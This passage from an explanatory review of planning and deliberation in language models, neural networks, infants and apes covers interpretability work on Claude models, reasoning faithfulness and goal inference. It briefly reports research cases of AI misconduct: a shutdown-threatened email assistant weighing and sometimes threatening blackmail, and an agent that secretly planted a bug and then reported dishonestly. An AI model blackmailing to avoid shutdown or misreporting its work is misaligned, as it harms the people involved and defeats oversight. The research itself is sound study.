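Evidence for longer plans is weaker, and most of it comes from decoding. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a paragraph from a 3-billion-weight Llama model's activations at the break just before it. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the text from their two methods had an average similarity of 0.43 and 0.55 to the real paragraph, compared with 0.20 for unrelated text. Text the model generated after seeing the real paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, so the activations contained about as much information as a short opening phrase.

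They had less success with whole documents. They could often recover the general subject of the coming text from the activations just after the prompt, but only 24% of their reconstructed outlines matched even minimal details. Recovering the subject is weak evidence of planning, because the subject is usually clear from the prompt.

In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another. Text reconstructed from its activations had a similarity to the second topic of only 0.12 before the paragraph break and 0.48 at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the model mostly represents the paragraph it is writing. They define planning as decodability, the standard that the counting example undermines, but that matters less here because they found little to decode.

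Models also plan only a short way ahead when they write out their reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a model's activations predict the next couple of steps fairly well, but that a precise plan for the whole solution doesn't appear early on. Longer foresight occurred mainly in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. Such solutions, like a list of even numbers, are easier to predict without a plan.

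Looking ahead can also mean keeping several possibilities open. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that when a problem had more than one correct answer, a model's activations retained information about correct answers it didn't give. They measured statistical dependence between compressed versions of the activations, averaged over many examples. This measurement can't show that the model compared the answers, or that the unused ones affected its choice.

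Researchers can use stories to look for plans that extend much further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories, averaging about 12 main events each. They labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was.

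Predicting events several scenes ahead from a language model's activations may not reveal a plan, because a reader could make similar predictions from the story so far. After two friends quarrel, for example, their relationship is likely to change again. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors using only the text written so far. Predictions from the activations were clearly better than those of both main text-based predictors only for the next event. For later events, there was no reliable sign that the activations contained more information than these predictors could extract from the text.

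They also tried to control the stories by steering OLMo, one of the four models, along the direction their probe used to predict relationship events. At one strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. The same method failed in Gemma, even though the probe had worked well there. Steering in either direction reduced these events at high strengths and often spoiled the writing.

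Jung and colleagues steered OLMo at every token, so they may have made it more likely to write scenes about relationships in general without changing a plan for any particular scene. A closer equivalent of the "rabbit" experiment would be to steer the model toward a specific later event, such as a reconciliation, at just one point in the story and see whether the scenes leading up to that event prepare for it.

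## Deliberation: silent steps, written reasoning and when to think

A system can have a plan without deliberating. A language model might settle on "rabbit" at a line break simply because "grab it" activates that word most strongly, then write a line to suit it. The baker does deliberate, because she works out that the shop will shut before she gets there, remembers this intermediate result and uses it to change her choice.

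Networks that play Sokoban solve more levels when they have to wait before moving, so they probably compute something useful while waiting. A language model's silent steps are harder to see, because there is no board on which to mark its planned moves.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for silent steps in several Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model goes on to write. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate an average:

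$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{texts},\;t\le u}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial a_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $a_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for the token in position $t$, and $z_u$ is the last layer's list for the token in position $u$, which is the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the second list changes when each number in the first changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over many positions in a thousand texts. They can then read any activation like this:

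$$\text{lens}(a_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell a_\ell)\big)$$

$J_\ell$ converts the activation into the form used by the last layer, and "norm" rescales it. $W_U$ is the table the model uses to turn last-layer activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

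The averaging matters because a concept can have a different effect in each text. In a question about legs, an activation for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8". Across a thousand unrelated texts, such specific effects mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to write "spider".

For each word at each layer, the lens finds the direction in which a small push raises that word's score most on average. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part a workspace, after global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. The paper takes no position on whether the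 models have experiences.

### From spider to ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens found that word in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "spider" for "ant". The swap exchanges an activation's strengths in the spider and ant directions, so 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

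The spider direction might already contain some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses "spider" to find "8".

They also tested whether the workspace matters more than the rest of the activations. For 90 questions, they estimated the full representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activations on other prompts that implied the same concept. They then split this representation into the part inside the workspace, which accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the part outside it.

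| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The lens directions alone | 60% |
| The part inside the workspace | 61% |
| The part outside the workspace | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's workspace values held fixed | 6% |

The larger part therefore affects the answer mainly by changing the smaller part. A probe that found "spider" in the larger part would correctly identify what the model represents, but it would miss the smaller part, which has most of the effect on the answer.

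When Opus 4.5 had to complete (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =, the lens showed the steps of the calculation in order, with 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42 a little deeper in the network, and 49 only in the last layers. In separate interventions, these numbers affected the result at the same depths.

### Silent steps that change a choice

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had a model make a choice rather than recall a fact such as the number of legs on a spider. They showed it a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, before the model answered, the workspace contained words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the model's choice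 in both cases.

Neel Nanda finds this result particularly convincing and can't think of a good alternative explanation. His commentary is one of three that Anthropic invited on the paper and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experiment does show that an intermediate step determines the model's choice. But the prompt had already named both strategies, and a rule like "repeat after a good outcome" doesn't require predicting what A or B would lead to. The model selects a strategy before it selects a letter, which is a very simple kind of deliberation.

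In a more realistic case, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair also planned to shut it down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that as the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never threatened blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional".

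An unstated judgement that the scenario was staged therefore seems to have influenced the model's behaviour. Nanda expects a real effect but considers this experiment less reliable. Removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what it writes early in a reply can affect what it does later.

A training experiment avoids part of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues took records of Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, cut them off partway and added a request to reflect. They trained the model to respond with relevant ethical principles, but never trained it on continuing the tasks. They then gave it 27 records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly planted one, and asked for a progress report. On a scale from 0 (honest) to 1, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked the model to reflect.

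After this training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the workspace before the model wrote its report. Removing 176 directions of this kind raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second test, where the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement. Training a model on what it would say if interrupted can thus change its behavior even without an interruption.

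### Automatic and flexible processing

Models can also use information without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in a language that the text never named, followed by different questions, and swapped the language in the workspace while the model processed the question. For a Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
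|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, with a French sentence added, changes language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar for all eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the workspace about equally often in every task, so it was present in the last two even though the model didn't rely on it.

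Sometimes information enters the workspace only when a task requires it. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. It was able to do this with no numbers visible in the workspace. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S".

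The researchers also suppressed the workspace as a whole by removing the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

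#### Comparison with habits in animals

The model's choice of author depends on the language in the workspace, but its continuation of the passage doesn't. This resembles the difference between goal-directed action and habit in rats.

But a rat with a habit presses the lever even though the food has lost its value, whereas the model kept writing Spanish because the passage was still in Spanish after the swap. Its automatic processing still used the relevant information, which it got from somewhere else. Rats also acquire habits through practice. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied fully trained models, so their experiments don't show whether a task stops depending on the workspace with practice.

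They also can't reliably predict which tasks will need the workspace, and they suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "doesn't need it". If so, the claim that automatic tasks survive without the workspace would be true by definition. It is informative only if there is some independent way to identify automatic tasks, such as how often similar ones occur in the training data.

A better test of deliberate control is whether a system can hold back its most likely response. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory and so have a stake in the result, proposed such a test in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. In the version that Gurnee and colleagues ran, a passage implied a concept without naming it, for example implying France by describing croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The model was asked to name either the implied concept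 or something else of the same kind. Removing the concept from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name it, but when the model was supposed to name something else, it gave the implied concept about five times as often. The model apparently needs the concept in the workspace to avoid naming it.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on conditioning. They say that people and other animals can learn to link a cue to an outcome without awareness if the two overlap in time, but not if a second or two separates them. The equivalent test for a language model uses sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the workspace impaired the model's prediction of the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were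 adjacent. The workspace may therefore help a model use even a simple association across a gap.

### Doubts about the workspace

If many processes can read the workspace, one change to it should affect many different answers. Replacing "France" with "China" in the workspace changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to fit China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101.

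Most failures came from concepts that were only weakly present in the workspace before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them in directions that don't match the words "two" or "three". We can't tell from a failed swap which explanation is right.

The second explanation is plausible because the lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. A list containing "shop", "shut" and "neighbour" could mean that the shop is shut and the baker should ask the neighbour, or that the neighbour has shut the shop. Dawlah and colleagues found that probes are poor at recovering who did what from the workspace, which suggests that this is a serious limitation for anyone trying to read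 a deliberation from it.

#### A partial replication

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They found similar but weaker effects when they changed what the model reported or told it to hold a concept in mind. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because the replication had errors or because the model is less capable.

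On the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy and that the model didn't answer them in two steps. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could combine a general idea of Frenchness with that of a capital and get "Paris" without first identifying France. In the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation for Claude. So the evidence for silent intermediate steps is good for the Claude models, but it's less clear how far it applies to others.

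#### One workspace or many useful directions

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept in their commentary that some representations are available for both reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next. Representations useful for arithmetic and for fiction, for example, might have little influence on each other. The lens selects directions with wide effects on a model's output, so it might group these representations together even if they work separately.

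This matters for deliberation because the baker has to bring the time, the shop's hours and the neighbour together in one line of thought. The calculation of 21, 42 and 49 shows that one result can lead to the next along a single chain, but it doesn't show a model comparing two options.

Dehaene and Naccache had a related doubt, since their theory says that information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and competes for limited room. In response, Gurnee and colleagues fed a model a blend of the internal codes for two countries. Early layers reflected its proportions, while later layers switched sharply to one country or the other. The estimate of 25 active directions also seemed high compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. In further analysis, many of these directions turned out to belong to the same idea, with perhaps six separate ideas across all the layers.

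#### No loop inside a single step

Activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself by looping. A transformer has no such loops, because each token passes once through a fixed number of layers. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference, though they accept that successive layers can do some of what loops do.

The main consequence for deliberation is that a model's layers limit how long a chain of silent steps can be, whereas the baker can think for as long as she likes. The model can go further only by writing something down and reading it back.

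#### Reports about inner states

Gurnee and colleagues also told a model that they might have put a thought into its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the question, it reported lightning, but the added direction didn't make it write the word earlier in its reply. The model named the added concept in most trials.

This is weaker evidence of introspection than it sounds. The lens finds directions that make a model say a particular word, so adding a direction should make its word a likely answer when the model has to name something. And when the researchers added no thought but began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected one, its most likely answer was "elephant".

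A model's reports about how it reached an answer are even less reliable. Dehaene and Naccache point to work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. People make similar mistakes about their own thinking. A model may have the right intermediate result in its workspace and still describe the process incorrectly.

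### Written reasoning

Most of today's strongest language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, writing out its reasoning made a model less dependent on its workspace. Suppressing the workspace reduced the model's performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

Training can produce this behaviour, as it did in R1-Zero, an experimental version of the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1-Zero learned from problems whose answers a program could check. Its training rewarded it for giving correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but included no examples of good reasoning. As training went on, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work, go back after mistakes and try other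 methods, and its accuracy on a difficult maths competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

As the law of effect would predict, sentences in which the model caught an error became more likely when a correct answer followed them. Reward can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already, so the first examples of checking had to come from the text it had learned to predict, which includes many examples of people correcting themselves. But the habit of checking is more general than the movement Thorndike's cats learned for one particular box. The model can check its work on problems it has never seen, and what it does next depends on what it finds.

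### Whether the written steps drive the answer

A model could also work out its answer silently and then write steps that look convincing. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this with chains of lookups about invented names. For example, the model might be told that Dax's teacher is Wug and Wug's rival is Fep, then asked for the rival of Dax's teacher. It has to write "Wug" as a step before it answers "Fep".

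In a second version of the prompt, Dax's teacher is Blick. Both versions state that Blick's rival is Zorp. The researchers ran the model on the second version and copied its activations for "Blick" into the first run, at the point where the model had written "Wug". The text still read "Wug", but if the model was using this step, it should now answer "Zorp". Only that answer counted as a success, not just any change in the model's answer.

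They tested two small models on questions with two to six lookups, and compared this method with the more common one of editing the written step:

| How often the answer changed as predicted | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations changed, all questions | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Activations changed, two lookups | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Activations changed, six lookups | 75–79% | 29.7% |
| Text edited, all questions | 88.2% | 67.6% |

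In the larger model, copying activations into a random position instead changed the answer as predicted only about 11% of the time. Changing the original fact in the prompt, which should be roughly the upper limit for such interventions, did so 83% of the time. So the larger model clearly used most of its written steps. The smaller model relied on its written steps less as the chains got longer, even though they should be more useful in longer chains.

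Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much models use their written reasoning. But their method may understate it, which could explain part of the gap. In the main test, they replaced the activations at the eighth layer, so "Wug" could still affect later words through the layers before it. Editing the text changes the name in every layer.

#### Steps after the answer has settled

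These lookups were designed so that every step mattered, which is often not true of reasoning on ordinary problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured, after each reasoning step, how likely a model was to give each answer if it stopped there. On a range of tasks, models usually moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer well before they finished reasoning, often in a single step. Later steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

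In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option in a multiple-choice science question a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 written steps. Yet its written calculation produced 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58, and the model then wrote that this result matched none of the options. The calculation therefore wasn't what made the model favour the correct option. In another case, a different model's probability for its answer to a maths problem jumped from 0 to 1 between the second and third steps. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such cases occur.

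Experiments that corrupt written reasoning can also mislead. If a model's reasoning ends with "so the answer is 12" and a researcher changes an earlier step but leaves that sentence alone, the model may still answer 12 by copying it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models reading a completed chain of reasoning mostly follow an explicit answer like this. The model may still have needed every step to reach 12 when it first wrote the reasoning.

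A step can be useful even after the answer settles. Someone who checks a sum and finds no error ends up with the same answer, but the check could have changed it. To find out whether a model is really checking its work, researchers could insert an error just before a check and see whether the model catches it. Scalena and colleagues' result suggests that late checks rarely improve the answer on the tasks they used, since skipping them lowered accuracy so little, but it doesn't show that the models would have ignored a mistake.

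### Choosing when to think

Thinking takes time, so a system that deliberates has to decide when thinking is worth the time. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a network to make this decision and compared it with people and rats.

The task was a four-by-four maze with a hidden goal. A player who left one side of the maze re-entered on the opposite side. After finding the goal, the player jumped to a random square and had to return to the goal, as many times as possible in 20 seconds. The walls and goal then changed. The 94 human participants paused longer when they were further from the goal, and before the first move after each jump, when they needed a new route.

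The recurrent network had 100 units and learned by reward over eight million rounds. At each point, it could either move or carry out a rollout, an imagined sequence of up to eight moves. A move took 400 milliseconds of its 20 seconds, and a rollout took 120 milliseconds. Rollouts were therefore worthwhile only if they each saved more than 0.3 of a move on average.

Much of this was built in. Jensen and colleagues wrote the rollout procedure, in which the network repeatedly chose a move as it normally would and predicted where that move would lead. They trained it to make these predictions, and fed the imagined moves back to it along with a signal for whether they had reached the goal. But they didn't specify when to run rollouts, how many to run or how to use the results. The network learned these things from reward, and its weights stayed fixed during the tests.

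#### What the rollouts do

After training, about 30% of the network's steps were rollouts. To see how they affected its choices, the researchers compared two rollouts from the same situation, one that reached the goal and one that didn't. The successful rollout made the network more likely to take the first move it had imagined, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely. This is deliberation in the full sense, because the network predicts the outcome of a course of action and the prediction changes what it does.

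Doing more rollouts in a row also shortened the network's routes, up to at least 15 rollouts. The benefit was much smaller when the researchers let the network run for just as long but blocked the rollouts' results, so it came mainly from those results rather than the extra time. The network earned less reward when it couldn't use rollouts. It also earned less when it did the same number at random moments, so it had learned when they were useful.

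#### The match with people and rats

The network ran more rollouts far from the goal and early in each return, where people also paused longer. When Jensen and colleagues made it follow each participant's moves, its probability of starting a rollout had a correlation of 0.19 with that person's thinking time. Distance to the goal alone had a correlation of 0.27 with thinking time. After they accounted for distance, the network's correlation was 0.07, still above chance. So the network explains why thinking more makes sense in some situations, but it predicts individual pauses only weakly.

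Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from rats in a similar maze with changing walls. When a rat stops, its place cells sometimes fire in an order that traces a path through the maze, which is called replay. Kay and colleagues found a different kind of activity, which alternated between two arms of a maze while rats were running. In the reanalysis, replayed paths avoided the current walls and passed through the goal more often than expected by chance. A rat was more likely to make the first move of a replayed path if the path reached the goal. This difference wasn't significant on trials where the rat couldn't know where the reward was.

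When a rat had several replays in a row, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal, as in the network. But nobody manipulated the replays, so they may reflect a choice the rat had already made. The rats' pauses didn't depend on their distance from the goal. Jensen and colleagues suggest this is because the rats had to wait several seconds for the next reward to become available anyway, so they lost little time by thinking.

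#### Thinking less with practice

As the network gained experience, it used fewer rollouts. Smaller networks tended to use more than larger ones. Both results make sense if rollouts make up for what a network can't yet work out immediately. This looks like the change from goal-directed action to habit in rats, but a rat with a habit ignores one of the relevant facts, while the trained network still took account of the walls and the goal when it acted without a rollout.

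People didn't need this much practice. They did well in the maze right after reading the instructions, probably because they could already plan and only had to apply that ability to a new problem. The network had to learn both the structure of the mazes and how to use rollouts from scratch.

Each rollout used up time in which the network could have earned more reward, and this was essential to what the network learned. A language model rewarded only for a correct final answer loses no reward by writing more steps. This may help explain why Scalena and colleagues found so much reasoning after the answer had settled, and suggests that such models would learn to stop sooner if each extra step reduced their reward.

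## Inferring another agent's goal from what it does

A planner starts with a goal and works out which moves would reach it. An observer can use the same knowledge in reverse to work out which goal would explain the moves it has seen. Predicting behaviour doesn't always require inferring a goal. Anyone who has watched a man turn left at the corner every morning can predict that he will turn left tomorrow. But if roadworks block the street on the left, knowing his habit doesn't help. An observer who knows that he is going to the shop can predict his detour, even if nobody has seen him take it before.

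Changing the obstacles tests whether an observer attributes a goal to an agent, because an agent with the same goal should then move differently. The test resembles outcome devaluation in rats, except that the observer has to predict another agent's behaviour instead of choosing its own.

### Planning in reverse

The standard formal account is inverse planning, which applies Bayes' rule to an agent's actions:

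$$P(g\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid g)\,P(g)$$

$P(g)$ is how likely goal $g$ seemed beforehand, and $P(a\mid g)$ is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take action $a$. To calculate the second of these, the observer needs a theory of how agents act. The usual one is that they are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to take efficient actions but sometimes don't:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}$$

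$Q_g(s,a)$ is the negative of the cost of reaching $g$ from situation $s$ when the agent takes action $a$ first. The choice rule is the same one used by Lind's simulated animals, but with calculated costs in place of stored values. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) calls $\beta$ a rationality parameter.

Suppose the neighbour is equally likely to be going to the shop or the station. Turning left at the corner saves about 1.4 minutes on the way to the shop but adds about 0.85 minutes on the way to the station. With costs in minutes and $\beta=1$, he turns left with probability 0.8 if he wants the shop and 0.3 if he wants the station. He turns left, so

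$$P(\text{shop}\mid\text{left})=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}\approx0.73$$

If the next corner offers the same choice and he turns left again, the probability rises to $0.64/(0.64+0.09)\approx0.88$. Each left turn multiplies the odds by 8/3, so a third would raise the probability to about 0.95.

The observer's conclusion also depends on obstacles and on how rational the agent is. If roadworks leave only the left turn open, he turns left whatever his goal, so the odds stay even. If both turns are open and $\beta=2$, a single left turn would raise the probability of the shop to 86%, because such a rational walker would rarely take the longer way to the station.

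The noisily rational rule treats every inefficient step as random, but people also make systematic mistakes. If the neighbour walks into a dead end because he didn't think far enough ahead, the rule counts each step as evidence for some other goal in that direction. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) instead models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds slips in carrying out an action and mistakes about the goal. An observer with a model like this can still believe the neighbour wants the shop while he walks the wrong way.

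The calculation can also help an agent influence observers. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses it to choose movements that make animated characters' goals clear to viewers.

All this describes what an observer could infer with the right knowledge. Whether infants or apes do anything similar is an empirical question.

### What infants expect

In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed 6- and 9-month-old infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two objects. Once the infants had lost interest, she swapped the objects' positions. The hand then reached either for the same object in its new place or for the other object in the old place. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, the infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other object, which suggests they expected it to reach for the same one.

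An association could explain this. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that infants may simply link a grasping hand more readily with the thing it grasps than with a location. The experiment doesn't show that they understood the person was reaching in order to get the toy.

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues had already designed a better test. Infants watched an animation in which a ball repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the obstacle. In one test event, the ball made the same jump as before, and in the other it went straight to its target. The straight path should have surprised infants who had learned only how the ball moves, whereas the unnecessary jump should have surprised infants who had attributed a goal to the ball. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at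 the jump.

A control experiment tested whether infants looked longer simply because jumps over nothing are interesting to watch. The obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump had never been necessary. The test events were identical, but the infants did not look longer at the jump.

Woodward and Jessica Sommerville found a similar pattern with a real hand. Twelve-month-olds saw it touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out a toy. After the toys had changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. This effect disappeared when the toys had been in front of the boxes, so that opening a box didn't help the hand get the toy. A link between the hand and the toy can't explain the difference, because the hand took the same toy in both versions.

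In another animation, a large ball chased a small one. The small ball went through a gap that was too narrow for the large one, which had to go round. The infants never saw the large ball catch the small one. When the gap was widened, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They also looked longer if the small ball stopped and the large one rolled past it. A rule such as "the large ball goes where the small one goes" might explain the second result, but it fits the first less well, since the infants had only seen the large ball go round.

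Csibra's explanation is that infants relate an action, its surroundings and its end state, and can work out any one from the other two. He stresses that they need no concept of beliefs or desires to do this. An infant could represent a location as the ball's goal without representing the ball as having a mind.

Liu and Spelke (2016) found related expectations in younger infants. In three experiments with 60 six-month-olds in total, the infants expected an agent facing a new obstacle to take the most efficient path, even if that agent had been inefficient before. They can't have learned this from that agent's behaviour. But the result is hard to reconcile with the jumping-ball control experiment, where infants who had seen an inefficient action formed no such expectation.

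### What replications have found

Most of this evidence depends on small differences in looking time. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. They looked 1.7 seconds longer at an expected but visually new event than at the last familiar one.

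Different factors influenced infants' responses to visual novelty and to unexpected events, which counts against sceptics' argument that infants only respond to visual changes. Longer exposure to the familiar event was associated with a larger response to visual novelty, while only the response to unexpected events varied with age, and it was smaller in older infants. One test for publication bias found signs of it in the studies of unexpected events, and another found none. The average also includes studies about physical objects, such as balls that float in mid-air, so it isn't an estimate for goals alone.

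This is fairly strong evidence that infants have expectations that go beyond what a scene looks like. It doesn't show where these expectations come from, because learned associations can also produce expectations.

The evidence is much weaker when researchers test whether infants predict an action before it happens. A 2012 study reported that 11-month-olds who saw Woodward's objects change places looked towards the familiar object's new position before the hand got there. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to repeat this in two laboratories. One ran five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, the last as close to the original as possible. The other tested 104 participants, including 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. Infants did not use the agent's goal to predict its action in any of the experiments, and instead looked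 where the agent had gone before.

Both patterns can occur in the same infants. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, 9-month-olds looked longer when an agent changed its goal, but before it reappeared, their eye movements tended to follow the old location. By 15 months, infants may be able to use the goal to predict if they have time. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, tested 40 infants, who predicted by goal after seeing a person grasp an object but not after seeing her brush it with the back of her hand. These predictions took longer than those based on location. So younger infants may use information about the goal to judge what has happened, but not quickly enough to predict what comes next.

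Gaze may also be a poor measure of prediction. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) tested 160 two-year-olds with the original videos from a well-known gaze experiment. Only about half looked to where the agent was about to act, even when they didn't have to consider what the agent believed. Two-year-olds surely have some idea of what people are trying to do, so their failure is more likely due to the test than to a lack of understanding.

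### Apes and the associative alternative

Apes did better than Ganglmayer's infants on a similar task. In *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions* (2014), Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call showed 22 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans videos of a human hand reaching for objects. After the objects had changed places, the hand stopped halfway between them. The apes looked towards the object the hand had grasped before, not towards that object's old location. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, the apes made no prediction. APS's *Great Apes Share Our Ability to Predict Goal-Oriented Actions* quotes Kano and Call's conclusion that humans aren't the only hominoids "sensitive to other individuals' goals".

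This experiment has the same weakness as Woodward's, because a link between the hand and the object is enough to explain the result. The claw condition doesn't rule this out, since captive apes have seen human hands pick up thousands of things and may form such links more readily for hands than for claws.

Other tests keep the movement the same and change the situation. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes one in which a person fed a chimpanzee from a bucket, then stood up and turned towards a second bucket further away. The chimpanzees usually rushed to the second bucket ahead of the person. If a walkie-talkie had just sounded in that direction, they stayed where they were for longer, presumably because they thought the person was going to fetch the walkie-talkie. But the sound might have distracted them. Claudia Uller also gave the barrier test to infant chimpanzees,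 and *When shapes are more than shapes* interprets the results as evidence that they too expect agents to pursue goals efficiently.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that general processes of learning, attention and memory can produce many results that look like mindreading. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argue that animals can learn quite abstract rules about behaviour without representing the mental states behind it. The dispute often centres on an experiment in which two chimpanzees compete for food, and the subordinate prefers food that the dominant one can't see. *Vicarious representation* describes this result as disputed but since replicated with adequate controls. The subordinate may understand what its rival can see, or it may have learned to avoid any food that a dominant animal is facing. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* calls the second explanation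 "smart behaviour reading".

More experiments of the same kind won't settle this, because a sceptic can propose a new rule for each one. Heyes and Povinelli have both suggested avoiding this problem by giving the observer an experience that only it has had. For example, a chimpanzee tries on two visors and finds that it can see through the red one but not the blue one. It then meets people wearing them. It has never seen anyone else behave in either visor, so it has no rule about how people wearing them behave.

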